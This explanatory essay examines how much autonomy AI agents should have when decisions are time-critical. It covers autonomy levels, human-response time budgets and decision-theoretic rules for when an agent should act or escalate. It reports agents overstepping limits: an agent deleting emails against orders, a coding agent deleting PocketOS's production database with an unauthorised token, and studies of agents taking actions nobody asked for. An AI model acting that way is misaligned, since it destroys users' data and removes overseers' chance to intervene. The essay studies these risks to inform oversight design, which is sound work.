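# How much autonomy AI agents should have in time-critical decisions

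## What makes an AI system an agent, and what makes a decision time-critical

An AI agent is an AI model that works in a loop with software tools. The model picks an action, software carries it out, and the model reads the result and picks the next action, until the task ends or someone stops it. Companies use agents to write code, sort email, answer customers and guard computer networks. Agents often work faster than people can follow, so an agent's mistake can do damage before anyone has looked at it. An attack that the agent was meant to stop can also do damage before anyone has looked at it. Somebody therefore has to decide in advance what the agent may do alone, and engineers, security agencies and AI companies disagree about how much to allow.

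The word "agent" has no settled meaning. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, compare two definitions. OpenAI's is "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, stresses that the model directs its own use of tools. Lassiter and Bent object that researchers use the word for both a program that calls one tool and a program that pursues a goal over many steps. A plain definition is enough for questions of oversight. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) counts as an agent any AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages.

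### From answering to acting

When a website's server runs out of disk space, a single-turn model, which answers one prompt and stops, can suggest a command that deletes old files. The engineer who reads the command may notice that it would also delete the customer records, and decide not to run it. The command has no effect until the engineer runs it, and the engineer can take all afternoon to decide. According to *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a chatbot often does harm when a person acts on its output, while an agent can do harm directly.

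A model with a tool can make a tool call, which is a request to software to do something, and the software runs the deletion. An engineer can prevent a mistake only by catching it before the call goes through. The software can allow for this by holding each request until the engineer approves it. An engineer who reads only the finished work will find mistakes too late to prevent them.

With a loop, the agent lists the folders, reads their sizes, deletes the largest, measures the free space and carries on. The engineer now has to read twenty commands instead of one, and each makes sense only in light of the earlier results. If the agent mistakes the live backups for old ones at step two, the later steps may all look reasonable. In *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026), Shyamal Anadkat, a former OpenAI engineer, says that a system with 95% accuracy on single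 steps becomes "chaotic" over twenty. If errors are independent and nothing corrects them, roughly one run in three would finish without an error (0.95^20 ≈ 0.36). This result is very sensitive to the accuracy per step. At 99.9%, 98 runs in 100 would have no errors. The loop also helps, because an agent that sees the disk is still full can try again.

Memory carries information from one step, or one day, to the next. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so on long tasks the software replaces older text with a shorter summary, a process engineers call compaction. The agent loses whatever the summary leaves out, which can include its orders. This happened in February 2026 to Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta. She had told an agent running on OpenClaw, a program for running agents on one's own computer, to suggest which emails to delete and to do nothing until she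 approved. In a post that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced, Yue explained that this had worked well on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was big enough to trigger compaction, the agent lost the instruction, and it began deleting emails. Anyone who relies on an order given at the start of a long task runs the same risk, and may get no warning when the agent loses the order.

An agent can also review its own work, using the same model or a fresh copy of it. Each check takes time but removes some errors before they have any effect. If self-checks caught half the errors in the twenty-step case, the share of clean runs would rise from 36% to about 60%. A self-check can also end in a question to the user. Anthropic found that its coding agent, Claude Code, asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, though the company warns that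 the agent may not be stopping at the right moments. Self-checks leave the engineer fewer mistakes to catch, but the model has missed the remaining ones twice, and there is some reason to expect that a person will find them hard to spot too.

Last, an agent can start other agents. One of these subagents clears the logs while another moves the backups and a third looks for duplicate files. The job finishes sooner, but the engineer, who could barely follow one list of actions, now has three. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, six cyber agencies from Australia, the US, Canada, New Zealand and Britain warn that agents may start subagents and pass work down chains that operators cannot always see, and that the whole process can run faster than humans can monitor it.

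### Capability, autonomy and authority

An agent's capability, autonomy and authority are separate, though easy to confuse. Capability is what the agent is able to do, given the skill of its model and what its tools can do. Autonomy is how far it acts without a person's involvement. Authority is what an accountable person has permitted it to do.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, argue that developers choose an agent's autonomy, which doesn't simply grow with its capability. An agent with only a calculator can run all day without supervision, while a far more powerful one can stop and ask before every step. Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, accept this distinction but think developers have to consider autonomy and capability together in practice. The less a person is around to correct errors, they argue, the less the agent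 should be able to change. One of their examples is an agent that continuously scans new legislation and posts briefings to an internal dashboard. The agent can safely run by itself because it cannot alter any official record. They also point out that whether someone can undo an action depends on the action, not on who authorised it.

An agent's capability exceeded its authority in April 2026 at PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car-rental businesses. According to The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”*, a coding agent found a mismatch in some credentials and fixed it by deleting a storage volume at the company's cloud provider. Nobody had authorised the agent to delete the database, but it had come across an access token that, unknown to the company, allowed deletions. The founder says in Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company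 database in nine seconds* that one call to the provider's software removed both the data and the backups. The Verge adds that part of the story comes from the chatbot's own account of itself, which is weak evidence, and that the company eventually got the data back.

The six agencies say that system designers or operators should decide which actions need a person's approval and should never leave that decision to the agent. That rule would apply here. An agent has bounded authority when an accountable person permits some actions in advance, within stated limits. Those actions and their limits make up the agent's action envelope.

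### Five levels of autonomy

Feng and colleagues define their levels by what is left for the user to do. In their example, a user wants a report on the economic effects of generative AI. The model, the tools and the request stay the same at every level, and only the user's role changes.

| Level | User's role | What the agent does | How the user keeps control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Helps on request; carries out its own suggestions only after the user agrees | Plans and directs the whole job |
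| 2 | Collaborator | Plans and works alongside the user | Edits the plan; can take over the agent's work at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | Leads the planning and the work, and asks for advice | Comments, asks for changes, pauses the agent; may have no way to take over |
| 4 | Approver | Works alone until it lacks something, gets stuck or reaches an action that needs sign-off | Names the actions that need approval, then approves or refuses |
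| 5 | Observer | Does everything alone, including getting round obstacles | Reads the logs; has an emergency off-switch |

For anyone worried about mistakes, the big change comes at level 4. Up to level 3, the agent asks the user questions often enough that the user knows roughly what is going on. At level 4, the user may hear nothing for an hour and then be asked to approve something. Feng and colleagues worry that users will approve such requests without checking them. They also note that an agent told to ask before "consequential" actions may not reliably recognise one. They say the risks of level 5 may outweigh its benefits in most cases, since small errors compound with nobody there to interrupt. They allow exceptions for closed test environments and for material so complex that a person's intervention would make the result worse.

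Many products already operate at the upper levels. Staufer and colleagues, including Feng, applied the scale to 30 widely used agents as they stood at the end of 2025. Chat assistants that act and then wait for the next message were at levels 1 to 3. Agents that operate a web browser were at levels 4 to 5, and users of some of them could not easily step in before the run finished. Business agents were at level 1 or 2 while people configured them by hand, but once in service they often operated at levels 3 to 5, triggered by a new email or a database change with no person involved.

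Twenty of the 30 products had a documented way to pause or stop the agent. Four ran autonomously with no documented stop option. Staufer and colleagues worked from public documents and did not test the products, so undocumented switches may exist, but they would be little help to a user who needs one in a hurry. According to the team's AI Agent Index website, developers had disclosed safety evaluations of the agent itself for only 4 of the 13 products with the highest autonomy.

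Two terms from the wider debate roughly match levels on this scale. With a human in the loop, an action waits until a person approves it. The sign-offs at level 4 work this way, and so does Claude Code by default. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that it asks before it runs a command or changes a file. With a human on the loop, which level 5 provides in its most minimal form, the agent acts while a person watches and can stop it.

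As people gain experience with an agent, they tend to move from approving its actions to watching it and stepping in when needed. In Anthropic's data from late 2025 and early 2026, new users of Claude Code let it act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a sign that they were still watching, which seems fair for software work, where people can test and reverse most results. But half of all turns ended within about 45 seconds, and watching helps only if the person can step in before the harm is done.

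### The time budget

A decision is time-critical when serious harm can occur before a person has time to respond. The time budget runs from the moment someone could first notice the problem until serious harm occurs.

A human response has to fit inside it, and engineers who study operators in nuclear plants have worked out what a response consists of. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, models it as detection, understanding, decision-making and action, plus coordination between teams. For one engineer and one agent the first four are enough: noticing, understanding, deciding and acting. Fire Engineering's *Human Reliability Quantification in Severe Nuclear Accidents* sets out the matching sum. It starts from the whole period between the first event and the bad outcome, then subtracts the delay before any warning sign appears, the time a crew needs to diagnose the problem and settle on a response,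 and the time to carry the response out. What remains is the margin. In terms of the time budget:

margin = time budget − (noticing + understanding + deciding + acting)

If the margin is negative, the person will respond too late, however good their judgement. Nuclear engineers plan for this. The American Nuclear Society's standard on manual actions, as summarised by the standards catalogue GlobalSpec, gives time criteria for deciding whether a safety action may be left to an operator or must be automatic. The comparison with AI agents is limited, because a reactor crew is awake, in a control room and rehearsed, whereas much of what agents do happens with nobody present. Response times also vary widely between people, so many responses will come too late even when the average margin is slightly positive.

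When an agent's action takes only seconds, a person has no time to intervene. An AI coding agent deleted PocketOS's production database and backups in nine seconds, which led to a 30-hour outage, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). People had even less time than that to respond, because the first visible sign of trouble was the destructive call itself. Only a safeguard already in place could have helped, such as a token without permission to delete or a pause for approval before the call.

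When a decision must be made within minutes, a person has some time to intervene, though sometimes not enough. Yue was watching when her agent started on the inbox. She asked it what it was doing at 6:00 p.m., told it not to do that at 6:01, and was typing in capitals by 6:03. She had noticed the problem, understood it and decided to stop the agent within about a minute, but the messages she sent from her phone did not stop it, and she had to run to the computer it was on.

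When people have hours to respond, the hardest part may be noticing the problem. The six agencies describe an agent that is told to keep a system running as much as possible and turns off security updates because they require restarts. The system then looks healthier than before, and harm occurs only when an attacker exploits a flaw that an update would have fixed, which may take hours or much longer. An engineer who noticed the change before then would have time to reverse it, but nothing prompts anyone to check.

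### The server at 3 a.m.

In one hypothetical case, a company uses an agent to guard its network overnight. At 3 a.m., while the on-call engineer is asleep, the agent sees a server that holds customer records sending a large amount of data to an address it has never contacted. This looks like theft, but it could also be a new backup service that an employee set up on Friday without telling anyone.

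The agent can wake the engineer and wait, which is escalation. It can cut the server off from the network, which stops the leak but also takes down whatever customers were using. It can sharply limit the server's outgoing traffic while the engineer wakes up, which is a holding action, a limited and reversible step that gives the engineer time to respond. Or it can log the event and carry on. If the company has planned well, it has also chosen a fail-safe default, which is what the system does if no decision arrives in time.

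A false negative lets the thief finish copying the data, which no one can undo, while a false positive blocks legitimate business. Avinash Vootkuri, a data scientist who built a security agent for a large company, told Goldman that the agent can err by shutting out legitimate customers, at a massive cost in revenue, or by letting a skilled attacker into the network.

Suppose that at the present rate the customer records will all be gone by 3:20. The time budget is twenty minutes. On an ordinary afternoon the engineer might need five minutes to see the alert and log in, eight to understand it, three to decide and one to act. That makes seventeen, with three to spare. (The loss also grows minute by minute, so waiting has a price even when the engineer makes the deadline, and any calculation of whether to wait has to include it.)

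At 3 a.m. the three minutes would probably be unusable, because people think badly just after waking, a condition researchers call sleep inertia. It typically lasts 15 to 30 minutes, according to *Exercising Caution Upon Waking*. Kovac, Vincent and colleagues (2023), in *A preliminary framework for managing sleep inertia in occupational settings*, report that some studies found effects for up to two hours, and that the impairment can be more severe when people wake between about 3 and 5 a.m. Sleep inertia impairs judgement as well as reaction speed. *Anchoring and Sleep Inertia* cites an experiment in which junior officers, woken early in the morning for a simulated crisis, made markedly worse decisions than a daytime group. Kovac and colleagues suggest waiting 30 minutes after waking before starting safety-critical work, but concede that emergencies do not always allow this. In this case,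 the emergency would end ten minutes before the recommended wait did.

What the agent does next depends on the autonomy level the company chose. At level 4, with disconnection on the list of actions that need approval, the agent raises the alarm and waits for an engineer to wake up and approve it. At level 5, the agent disconnects the server itself, and the engineer finds out in the morning.

People hold three main views about which of these the company should want. The first is that a person should approve every high-impact action, even though that means accepting the loss on nights when nobody wakes in time. The second is that the agent should act alone within limits that an accountable person has set in advance, so it might slow the transfer but not shut down the server. The third is that attacks and failures now move so fast that agents have to act at machine speed, with people reviewing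 the results afterwards. Much of the disagreement is about four questions: whether a person can judge well in the time available, whether a hurried agent can catch its own mistakes, whether anyone can stop or undo a fast action, and whether agents working in parallel stay under control.

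## How to calculate whether an agent should act or wait for a person

The engineer asleep at 3 a.m. would probably make a better decision than the agent, but waiting for it does harm. Researchers at the University of Southern California faced the same tradeoff in 2000, when they let software agents manage their calendars.

### Electric Elves

Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2002), in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, describe Electric Elves, a system that their research group used every day from June to December 2000. Each of about ten users had an agent called Friday, which tracked the user's location, moved meetings when the user was running late, volunteered the user for presentations and ordered lunch. Friday followed rules learned from examples and, later, a computed plan; it had no language model. Its hardest decision was whether to tell the other attendees that its user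 would make a meeting on time. The user could usually judge this better than Friday, but might not answer, and the other attendees were kept waiting in the meantime.

At first, Friday learned from each user's past choices which decisions to make alone and which to hand over to the user. When it handed one over, it waited indefinitely for an answer. Colleagues wasted time at the meeting room because Friday was waiting for a user who never replied.

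The researchers then added a time-out, so that Friday acted on its own if the user had not replied within five minutes. Performance improved, but once the system ran around the clock it made some dramatic mistakes. When the time ran out, Pynadath's agent wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting, and Tambe's agent volunteered him for a presentation he did not want to give. Some failures had other causes. Tambe's agent also cancelled a meeting with the division director because it had generalised too far from its training examples. Another agent postponed a meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time, because its rule did not account for the nuisance to everyone else.

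Waiting indefinitely failed because it ignored the harm caused by delay. The time-out limited the delay but treated all decisions alike. Users took an average of five minutes to answer at their desks, an hour on a handheld computer, and about two days when deciding whether to give a presentation. If replies arrive at random around those averages, about 63% of replies from desks and 8% of those from handhelds arrive within a five-minute limit. Friday therefore nearly always made the decision for anyone away from their desk. That did little harm when its judgement was about as good as the user's. In other cases, the researchers valued the user's decision at ten times Friday's, which made the time-out a bad rule.

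### Strategies instead of fixed rules

Scerri and colleagues replaced the fixed rules with a calculation that needs four inputs. The first is the expected quality of a decision, EQ, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. The person and the agent each have their own EQ, and someone who rarely errs can still have a low one if the errors are disastrous. The second is P(t), the probability that a reply arrives at time t. The third is W(t), the total harm done by time t because nobody has decided. It rises until a deadline, after which waiting does no further harm. The fourth is the set of holding actions, which allow more time for a decision but also do some harm themselves, such as postponing the meeting by 15 minutes.

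A strategy is a sequence of such moves, which the researchers write as a string of letters. H gives the decision to the human, A gives it to the agent, and D gains more time for the decision. H(5)A means "ask the human, wait up to five minutes, then let the agent decide". Friday's original strategy was H, and the time-out changed it to H(5)A.

The expected utility of asking and then taking back control at time T is an average over the moments at which a reply might come:

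value of H(T)A = ∫₀ᵀ P(t) × [EQ(human) − W(t)] dt + (chance of no reply by T) × [EQ(agent) − W(T)]

The integral covers cases where the person replies in time. The remaining term covers cases where the agent has to decide after all, after the delay has already caused losses.

For a small meeting where the user was in the office and participating actively, the researchers estimated scores of 14.8 for acting at once, −277 for waiting indefinitely, and 41.9 for asking the user before taking back control. For a large meeting where the user was away from the department and participating only passively, asking first and acting at once both scored 14.6, and adding a postponement lowered the score to 7.7. The large negative scores for waiting indefinitely partly reflect an assumption that the penalty for waiting grows exponentially, but the researchers also show that no strategy is best for every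 combination of reply times and penalties.

So Friday needed to choose a strategy for each situation. The researchers switched to a Markov decision process, which works out the best action for every state the agent might be in. Each meeting had 2,800 states. The agents monitored nearly 700 meetings over seven months, and after the switch they never repeated the mistakes described above. This is decent evidence that the method works, though all the users were in or around one research group and the worst likely outcome was a missed meeting.

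The researchers also varied the penalty for postponing a meeting and counted the states in which the computed plan had Friday ask its user. Friday asked most often when the penalty was moderate, and acted more autonomously when it was very low or very high. If the penalty is very low, a needless postponement does little harm, so Friday can go ahead without asking. If it is very high, postponing is clearly the wrong choice. Only a moderate penalty leaves the right answer unclear enough to justify interrupting the user. Similarly, an agent guarding a network wouldn't need to ask before a harmless slowdown of one server, or before ruling out a shutdown of the whole company.

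### The 3 a.m. case in numbers

The same calculation works for the server that may be leaking customer records. The numbers here are illustrative, not measured. Suppose the agent's own decision is worth 60 points and the engineer's is worth 95. Replies arrive at random, after 10 minutes on average, or at a rate of 0.1 per minute. At minute t, waiting loses 0.5t points per minute, because the thief reaches increasingly sensitive records. To keep the arithmetic simple, the theft has no fixed end at 3:20, so the rate of loss keeps rising.

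Acting at once yields 60. Waiting indefinitely always gets the engineer's 95 eventually, but losses during the wait average 50, which leaves 45. Over 40% of those losses come from the 5% of nights on which the engineer takes more than half an hour.

To find the best time to take back control, suppose that nobody has replied by minute t and the agent is considering whether to wait a little longer. Replies come at a rate of 0.1 a minute, and a reply would improve the decision by 95 − 60 = 35 points. Waiting therefore gains 0.1 × 35 = 3.5 points per minute on average, and it costs 0.5t. The harm already done doesn't matter, because the agent cannot undo it by acting now. The rule is:

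keep waiting while reply rate × (EQ of the human − EQ of the agent) > current cost of waiting per minute

The two sides are equal when 3.5 = 0.5t, so t is seven minutes. The engineer has about an even chance of replying by then. Compared with acting at once, H(7)A gains 17.6 points from the chance of a better decision and loses 7.8 to waiting, which brings its total to about 70.

The take-back time depends on how good the engineer's decision would be. If sleep inertia cut its value from 95 to 80, the agent should wait only four minutes. The time also depends on how the harm grows. If waiting cost a steady 3 points per minute, the expected gain of 3.5 would always be larger, and the agent should never take back control. Scerri and colleagues prove more generally that if the cost of waiting doesn't accelerate and a reply stays equally likely each minute, an agent that was right to ask should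 keep waiting.

The agent could also take a holding action by limiting the server's outgoing traffic. This loses 5 points in disrupted business but reduces the loss from waiting to 0.1t per minute. In the original model a holding action sets the clock back, but slowing the clock, as here, suits a leak better. The gain from waiting is still 3.5 points per minute, so the agent now takes back control when 3.5 = 0.1t, at 35 minutes. The engineer has a 97% chance of replying by then, and the value rises to about 80.

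| Strategy | Agent takes back control | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | Immediately | 60 |
| Ask and wait indefinitely | Never | 45 |
| Ask, then decide if nobody replies | After 7 minutes | About 70 |
| Limit traffic, ask, then decide if nobody replies | After 35 minutes | About 80 |

The holding action would be worth using even if it lost up to about 15 points, but that limit depends on how fast people reply. If the engineer answered after one minute on average, limiting the traffic would gain almost nothing in return for the 5 points lost. If the average were 30 minutes, a reply would so rarely come in the extra time that the agent would do very slightly better without limiting the traffic. Scerri and colleagues also found that delaying a decision helps most when a reply is neither very likely nor very unlikely.

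The choice is simpler when delay does no harm. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) show in *Act or Escalate?* that an agent should escalate when its chance of being right is below 1 − (cost of asking ÷ cost of an error). If an error costs four times as much as asking, the agent should ask whenever it is less than 75% sure. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) also accounts for the chance that the senior decision maker is wrong and the cost of the remaining work. Suppose the senior is right 95% of the time, an error costs 100 and escalating costs 5. A junior agent that has finished its work should then escalate if it is less than 90% sure. If it has ten steps left at 0.5 each, the threshold rises to 95%, because escalating early saves the cost of those steps.

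### Many agents and one person

These calculations treat each decision as if it were the only one. But an engineer may get questions from a dozen agents, and Scerri and colleagues warned that sending many decisions to one user makes a prompt reply to any of them less likely.

*Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) uses queueing theory to model a team that reviews AI output arriving at random times. The average wait is proportional to ρ/(1 − ρ), where ρ is the share of the team's capacity already in use. This factor is 4 at 80% of capacity and 19 at 95%, so a team that takes on a little more work can become far slower to respond. In this model, overloaded reviewers rationally check fewer outputs, and AI relieves an overloaded team only if reviewing and fixing its work takes less attention than doing the job by hand. These results are theoretical and don't draw on data from a real workplace.

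A queue of alerts changes the 3 a.m. calculation a lot. Suppose other agents' alerts raise the engineer's average reply time from 10 minutes to 30. Without a holding action, the agent should now take back control after a little over two minutes, and asking is worth barely one point more than acting at once. Agents that ask too often therefore slow down replies to every other agent, which gives those agents a reason to act without asking.

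*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) studies how agents could share one person's attention better. In its model, each agent lacks one piece of information, such as the longest delivery time a buyer will accept. The agent can search old records for the answer, do work that doesn't require it, or send the person a question. The person is available only some of the time and answers at most one question per period. The model applies a penalty for each period a task remains unfinished, as well as penalties for searches, interruptions and answers.

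They prove that no score computed for each task separately can always pick the right question to answer first. In their example, task A is urgent, and its missing information has a 75% chance of being in the records. Task B is less urgent, and the chance is 10%. If those are the only tasks, the person should answer A first. But if there is also a third, less urgent task, C, that only the person can resolve, the person should answer B first, because A's agent will probably find its answer in the records and leave the person free for C.

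Calculating the best plan exactly is practical only when there are few tasks. Wang and colleagues therefore solve each task and each pair of tasks exactly, and use the results to estimate how much each question delays the others. In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, this pairwise method was on average 0.07% worse than the best possible plan. It beat three simple rules, such as always asking about the most urgent task, by 18% to 31% on average. A method that ignored these delays was only 1.24% worse than the best plan in these small cases, but with 48 tasks the pairwise method beat it by 12%.

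They also ran a small test in which real AI agents, running on gpt-6.1-sol, chose suppliers. When the person was seldom available and searching was expensive, the pairwise method cost an average of 11% less than the method that ignored delays. With ten runs and a standard deviation of 27%, this result shows little on its own, though it is close to the 9% that their mathematical model predicted. When the person was always available and searching was expensive, the two methods cost the same.

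The number of questions an agent asks is a poor measure of its performance. *PACT* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) scores a household robot by dividing its accuracy by one plus its average number of questions per step. A robot that is right 90% of the time and asks a question at every other step scores 0.6, the same as one that is right 60% of the time and never asks. Wang and colleagues show that an agent with other work to do can be better off asking sooner, because the answer can arrive while it works. Letting agents withdraw questions they have since answered themselves can increase the number of questions while reducing the overall loss. A score like *PACT*'s would penalize the agent for the extra questions, however much delay they saved.

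In Wang and colleagues' model, however, agents never act on a guess, so their decisions can be late but not wrong. The model therefore doesn't cover an agent that must choose between making a poor decision now and making a good one too late.

*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) allows for wrong answers. A language model answers a stream of questions and can defer any of them to a queue of experts, who are always right. The best policy is to defer when the expected penalty for an error exceeds the penalty for deferring, which includes the delay that one more question in the queue imposes on later ones. In the experiments, the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, 0.25 for an expert review, and 0.03 per round for each queued question. With these values, the best policy never defers an answer that has more than about a 69% chance of being right, and it keeps even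 less reliable answers as the queue grows.

These chances are unknown at the start, and the system finds out whether an answer was right only if an expert reviews it. If it overestimates the reliability of a certain kind of answer early on, it stops sending such answers for review, and the estimate is never corrected. Saketos and colleagues' algorithm avoids this by treating the model as about as unreliable as the evidence so far allows. It therefore sends many answers for review at first and fewer as evidence comes in.

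The tests used two sets of maths problems and one of medical exam questions. The system judged its confidence by generating 20 answers and counting how many agreed. On the maths problems, a policy that took this agreement at face value did about as well as the learning algorithm. On the medical questions, the two models reported were right only 79% and 68% of the time even when all 20 answers agreed. Compared with the best policy, trusting the agreement on these questions added 20 to 65 times as much cost as using a variant of the learning algorithm. An agent that disconnects servers at night could also trust its own confidence too much if nobody reviews its decisions afterwards.

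### What the calculation leaves out

The 3 a.m. example assumes that the agent knows the reply rate and the quality of both decisions. In reality it would have to estimate them. Suppose it believes that replies take 10 minutes on average when they really take 30. If it takes back control after seven minutes, the expected value is about 57, compared with 61 for the correct take-back time and −355 for waiting indefinitely. So even a badly chosen take-back time removes most of the risk in asking. Wang and colleagues found something similar when they gave their method wrong probabilities. Its average result stayed within 1% of the best plan's, and the largest gap in any single case was about 10%.

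The agent's estimate of its own accuracy is harder to trust, since language models often misjudge how likely they are to be right. Even when given that estimate, they don't reliably apply the rule. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told eight models, mostly small or older ones, how accurate a prediction was likely to be, and estimated the accuracy at which each switched from mostly escalating to mostly acting. One model switched at 53%, while two escalated so often that their fitted thresholds were above 100%. Training can teach an agent to do the calculation, but someone still has to supply the numbers. One model trained to write out the expected costs made almost perfect choices, but when the researchers removed the accuracy figure, it made one up, and about 16% of its choices were wrong.

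Rare catastrophes are a more serious problem. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the agent, acting alone, destroys something worth 10,000 points. That lowers the value of its decision from 60 to −40 and raises the take-back time from seven minutes to 27. If the chance is 0.1%, the take-back time is nine minutes. Hardly anyone could learn from experience which probability is right, because that would take hundreds or thousands of similar nights. The calculation will also omit catastrophes that nobody foresees. For example, nobody at PocketOS knew that the token their coding agent found could delete the production database. Waiting can be catastrophic too, and an unlikely but ruinous leak would shorten the take-back time.

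Finally, some people hold that a person should make certain decisions whatever the calculation recommends. Electric Elves let users set such limits. They could, for example, forbid Friday to move a meeting to lunchtime or to act alone shortly before a meeting, and the planner put these prohibitions ahead of any gain in expected value. Ten such rules, collected from all the users, eliminated 1,180 of the 2,760 states in one version of the meeting planner.

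The calculation can at least estimate how much a prohibition of this kind reduces the value of the agent's best option. Suppose the company decides that only a person may disconnect the server. If the agent can only ask, the value falls from about 70 points to 45. If it may limit the traffic while it waits, the rule lowers the value by less than half a point, because the engineer almost always replies in time. But if replies take 30 minutes on average, the same policy is worth 0 points, compared with about 61 for an agent that may decide for itself.

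## The view that a person should approve every high-impact action

A company that lets only a person disconnect its servers can lose a great deal on a night when nobody answers. People who favour such a rule accept this risk because they think agents acting alone will cause worse losses, and that most companies could arrange for somebody to answer.

The most practical version of this view is the guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate and five other cyber agencies published in May 2026. They tell organisations to prevent agents from taking any high-impact action without a person's prior approval. Their examples include resetting a system, sending data out of the network and deleting critical records. If someone asks an agent to delete logs, the system should hold the request until a person has reviewed it. For high-stakes actions, they want several agents to agree and a person to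 approve as well. They also want organisations to put reversibility ahead of efficiency, and to use agents only for low-risk tasks. If every organisation limited agents to low-risk tasks, high-impact requests would be rare, so the approval rule is partly a safeguard against agents that stray from a safe task into a dangerous one.

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, rank AI systems by how much control people have given up. The highest level is a system that can write and run its own code "beyond predefined constraints". They assess how more autonomy affects 14 values, such as privacy, safety and efficiency. They find that some benefits grow, but so do the risks to safety, security and privacy, and that going all the way to full autonomy has no clear benefit. They accept semi-autonomous systems as long as people can still say "no".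 This requires less than prior approval, since a person can also say no by stopping an agent that has already started.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) applies similar reasoning to weapons. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, selects and strikes targets without further human intervention. Its user doesn't know exactly whom or what it will hit, or when. The ICRC holds that people must judge whether an attack is lawful and cannot delegate that judgement to a machine. It wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people, and any whose effects nobody can predict. An ICRC representative stressed to Al-Monitor (2026) that it does not want to ban all autonomous weapons. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC asks governments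 to restrict the rest to striking objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, radars and warships.

So the ICRC does not ask for a person to approve every shot a ship's gun fires at incoming missiles. A person can safely decide in advance only if the relevant facts will stay the same, and an incoming missile will still be a missile when the gun fires. But a civilian bus that carried soldiers this morning may carry civilians by the afternoon, and a soldier may surrender a second before the strike. The same applies to the server at 3 a.m., because the company set the limit on Friday morning without knowing that an employee would set up a backup service that afternoon.

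### Misjudged requests

Approval is most useful if agents often do things their users did not want and cannot tell when they are doing it. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents harmless tasks and looked for extra actions, such as deleting unrelated files or changing settings the user had not mentioned. The test covered 500 scenarios and roughly 7,500 runs, according to *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026). Agents took substantially more extra actions in products that let them proceed freely than in OpenHands, which asks before it continues.

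Qu and colleagues found that Claude Code never overstepped when the prompt stated what it was allowed to do, but overstepped in 17.1% of the same scenarios when they removed that statement. They conclude that the agent had been matching the statement's wording rather than working out the limits of the task.

People who prefer to set limits in advance could cite the same result, because stating the limits plainly reduced the rate to zero. But users rarely state limits for every task, and they would have to foresee what the agent might try. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) describes an agent that, while helping with a trip, phones the airport without being asked or reads the user's bank activity to help with the budget. The researchers scripted these actions for an experiment, so they aren't evidence of how often agents do such things.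 The examples do show why limits are hard to write, since some users would be pleased with both actions and others would be appalled.

The six agencies describe a more dangerous hypothetical, in which a malicious insider asks an update agent to install a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent has permission to write almost anywhere, so it installs the patch and deletes the logs. A person who had to approve the deletion might wonder why a patch required it, at least if they read the request properly. Experiments on approval prompts try to measure whether people do.

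*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) adds that as agents become more autonomous, they have more opportunities to go beyond a request, and users have fewer chances to intervene before an action takes effect. An approval step restores some of users' chances to intervene where a mistake would do the most damage.

### Responsibility and blame

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias coined the term "responsibility gap" for a problem with machines that learn. As *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) explains, the manufacturer lacks control over what such a machine does and is therefore hard to hold responsible. Society must then either ban the machine or accept that nobody is responsible for its actions. The philosopher Robert Sparrow later applied the argument to autonomous weapons.

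*Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) describes four responsibility gaps identified by Santoni de Sio and Mecacci. In the first, nobody is to blame. In the second, nobody can explain the action to the people it affected, and in the third, nobody can explain it to the public. In the fourth, called an active responsibility gap, nobody is in a position to prevent the harm. Requiring a person's approval is supposed to close all four, because one identifiable person knew what the agent was about to do, could have refused and can be asked why they didn't.

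The ICRC makes a legal argument of this kind. Some rules of war apply specifically to "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and the ICRC holds that those people stay accountable for judging whether the attack is lawful. They have not met that obligation if no person made the judgement.

However, an organisation can make someone accountable without requiring them to approve each action. Under the Australian Government's technical standard for agents, agencies are to assign a human who is accountable for an agent's decisions, including those it makes autonomously over many steps. The standard allows either a human in the loop or a human on the loop, and lists ways for people to intervene in irreversible or high-risk actions as one possible form of oversight. Supporters of prior approval can reply that this settles who answers for harm but may leave nobody able to prevent it, if the accountable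 official finds out only afterwards. This objection is strong when an organisation merely names an official, but weaker when the official carefully set the agent's limits, because that decision could prevent harm. The argument from responsibility shows that a person must have made some decision, but it needs the ICRC's further point, that circumstances can change after the limits are set, to show that a person must have decided on the particular action.

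According to *Consent Chain Degradation in Embodied Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), the philosopher John Danaher argued that responsibility gaps can sometimes be desirable because they spare people the burden of tragic choices.

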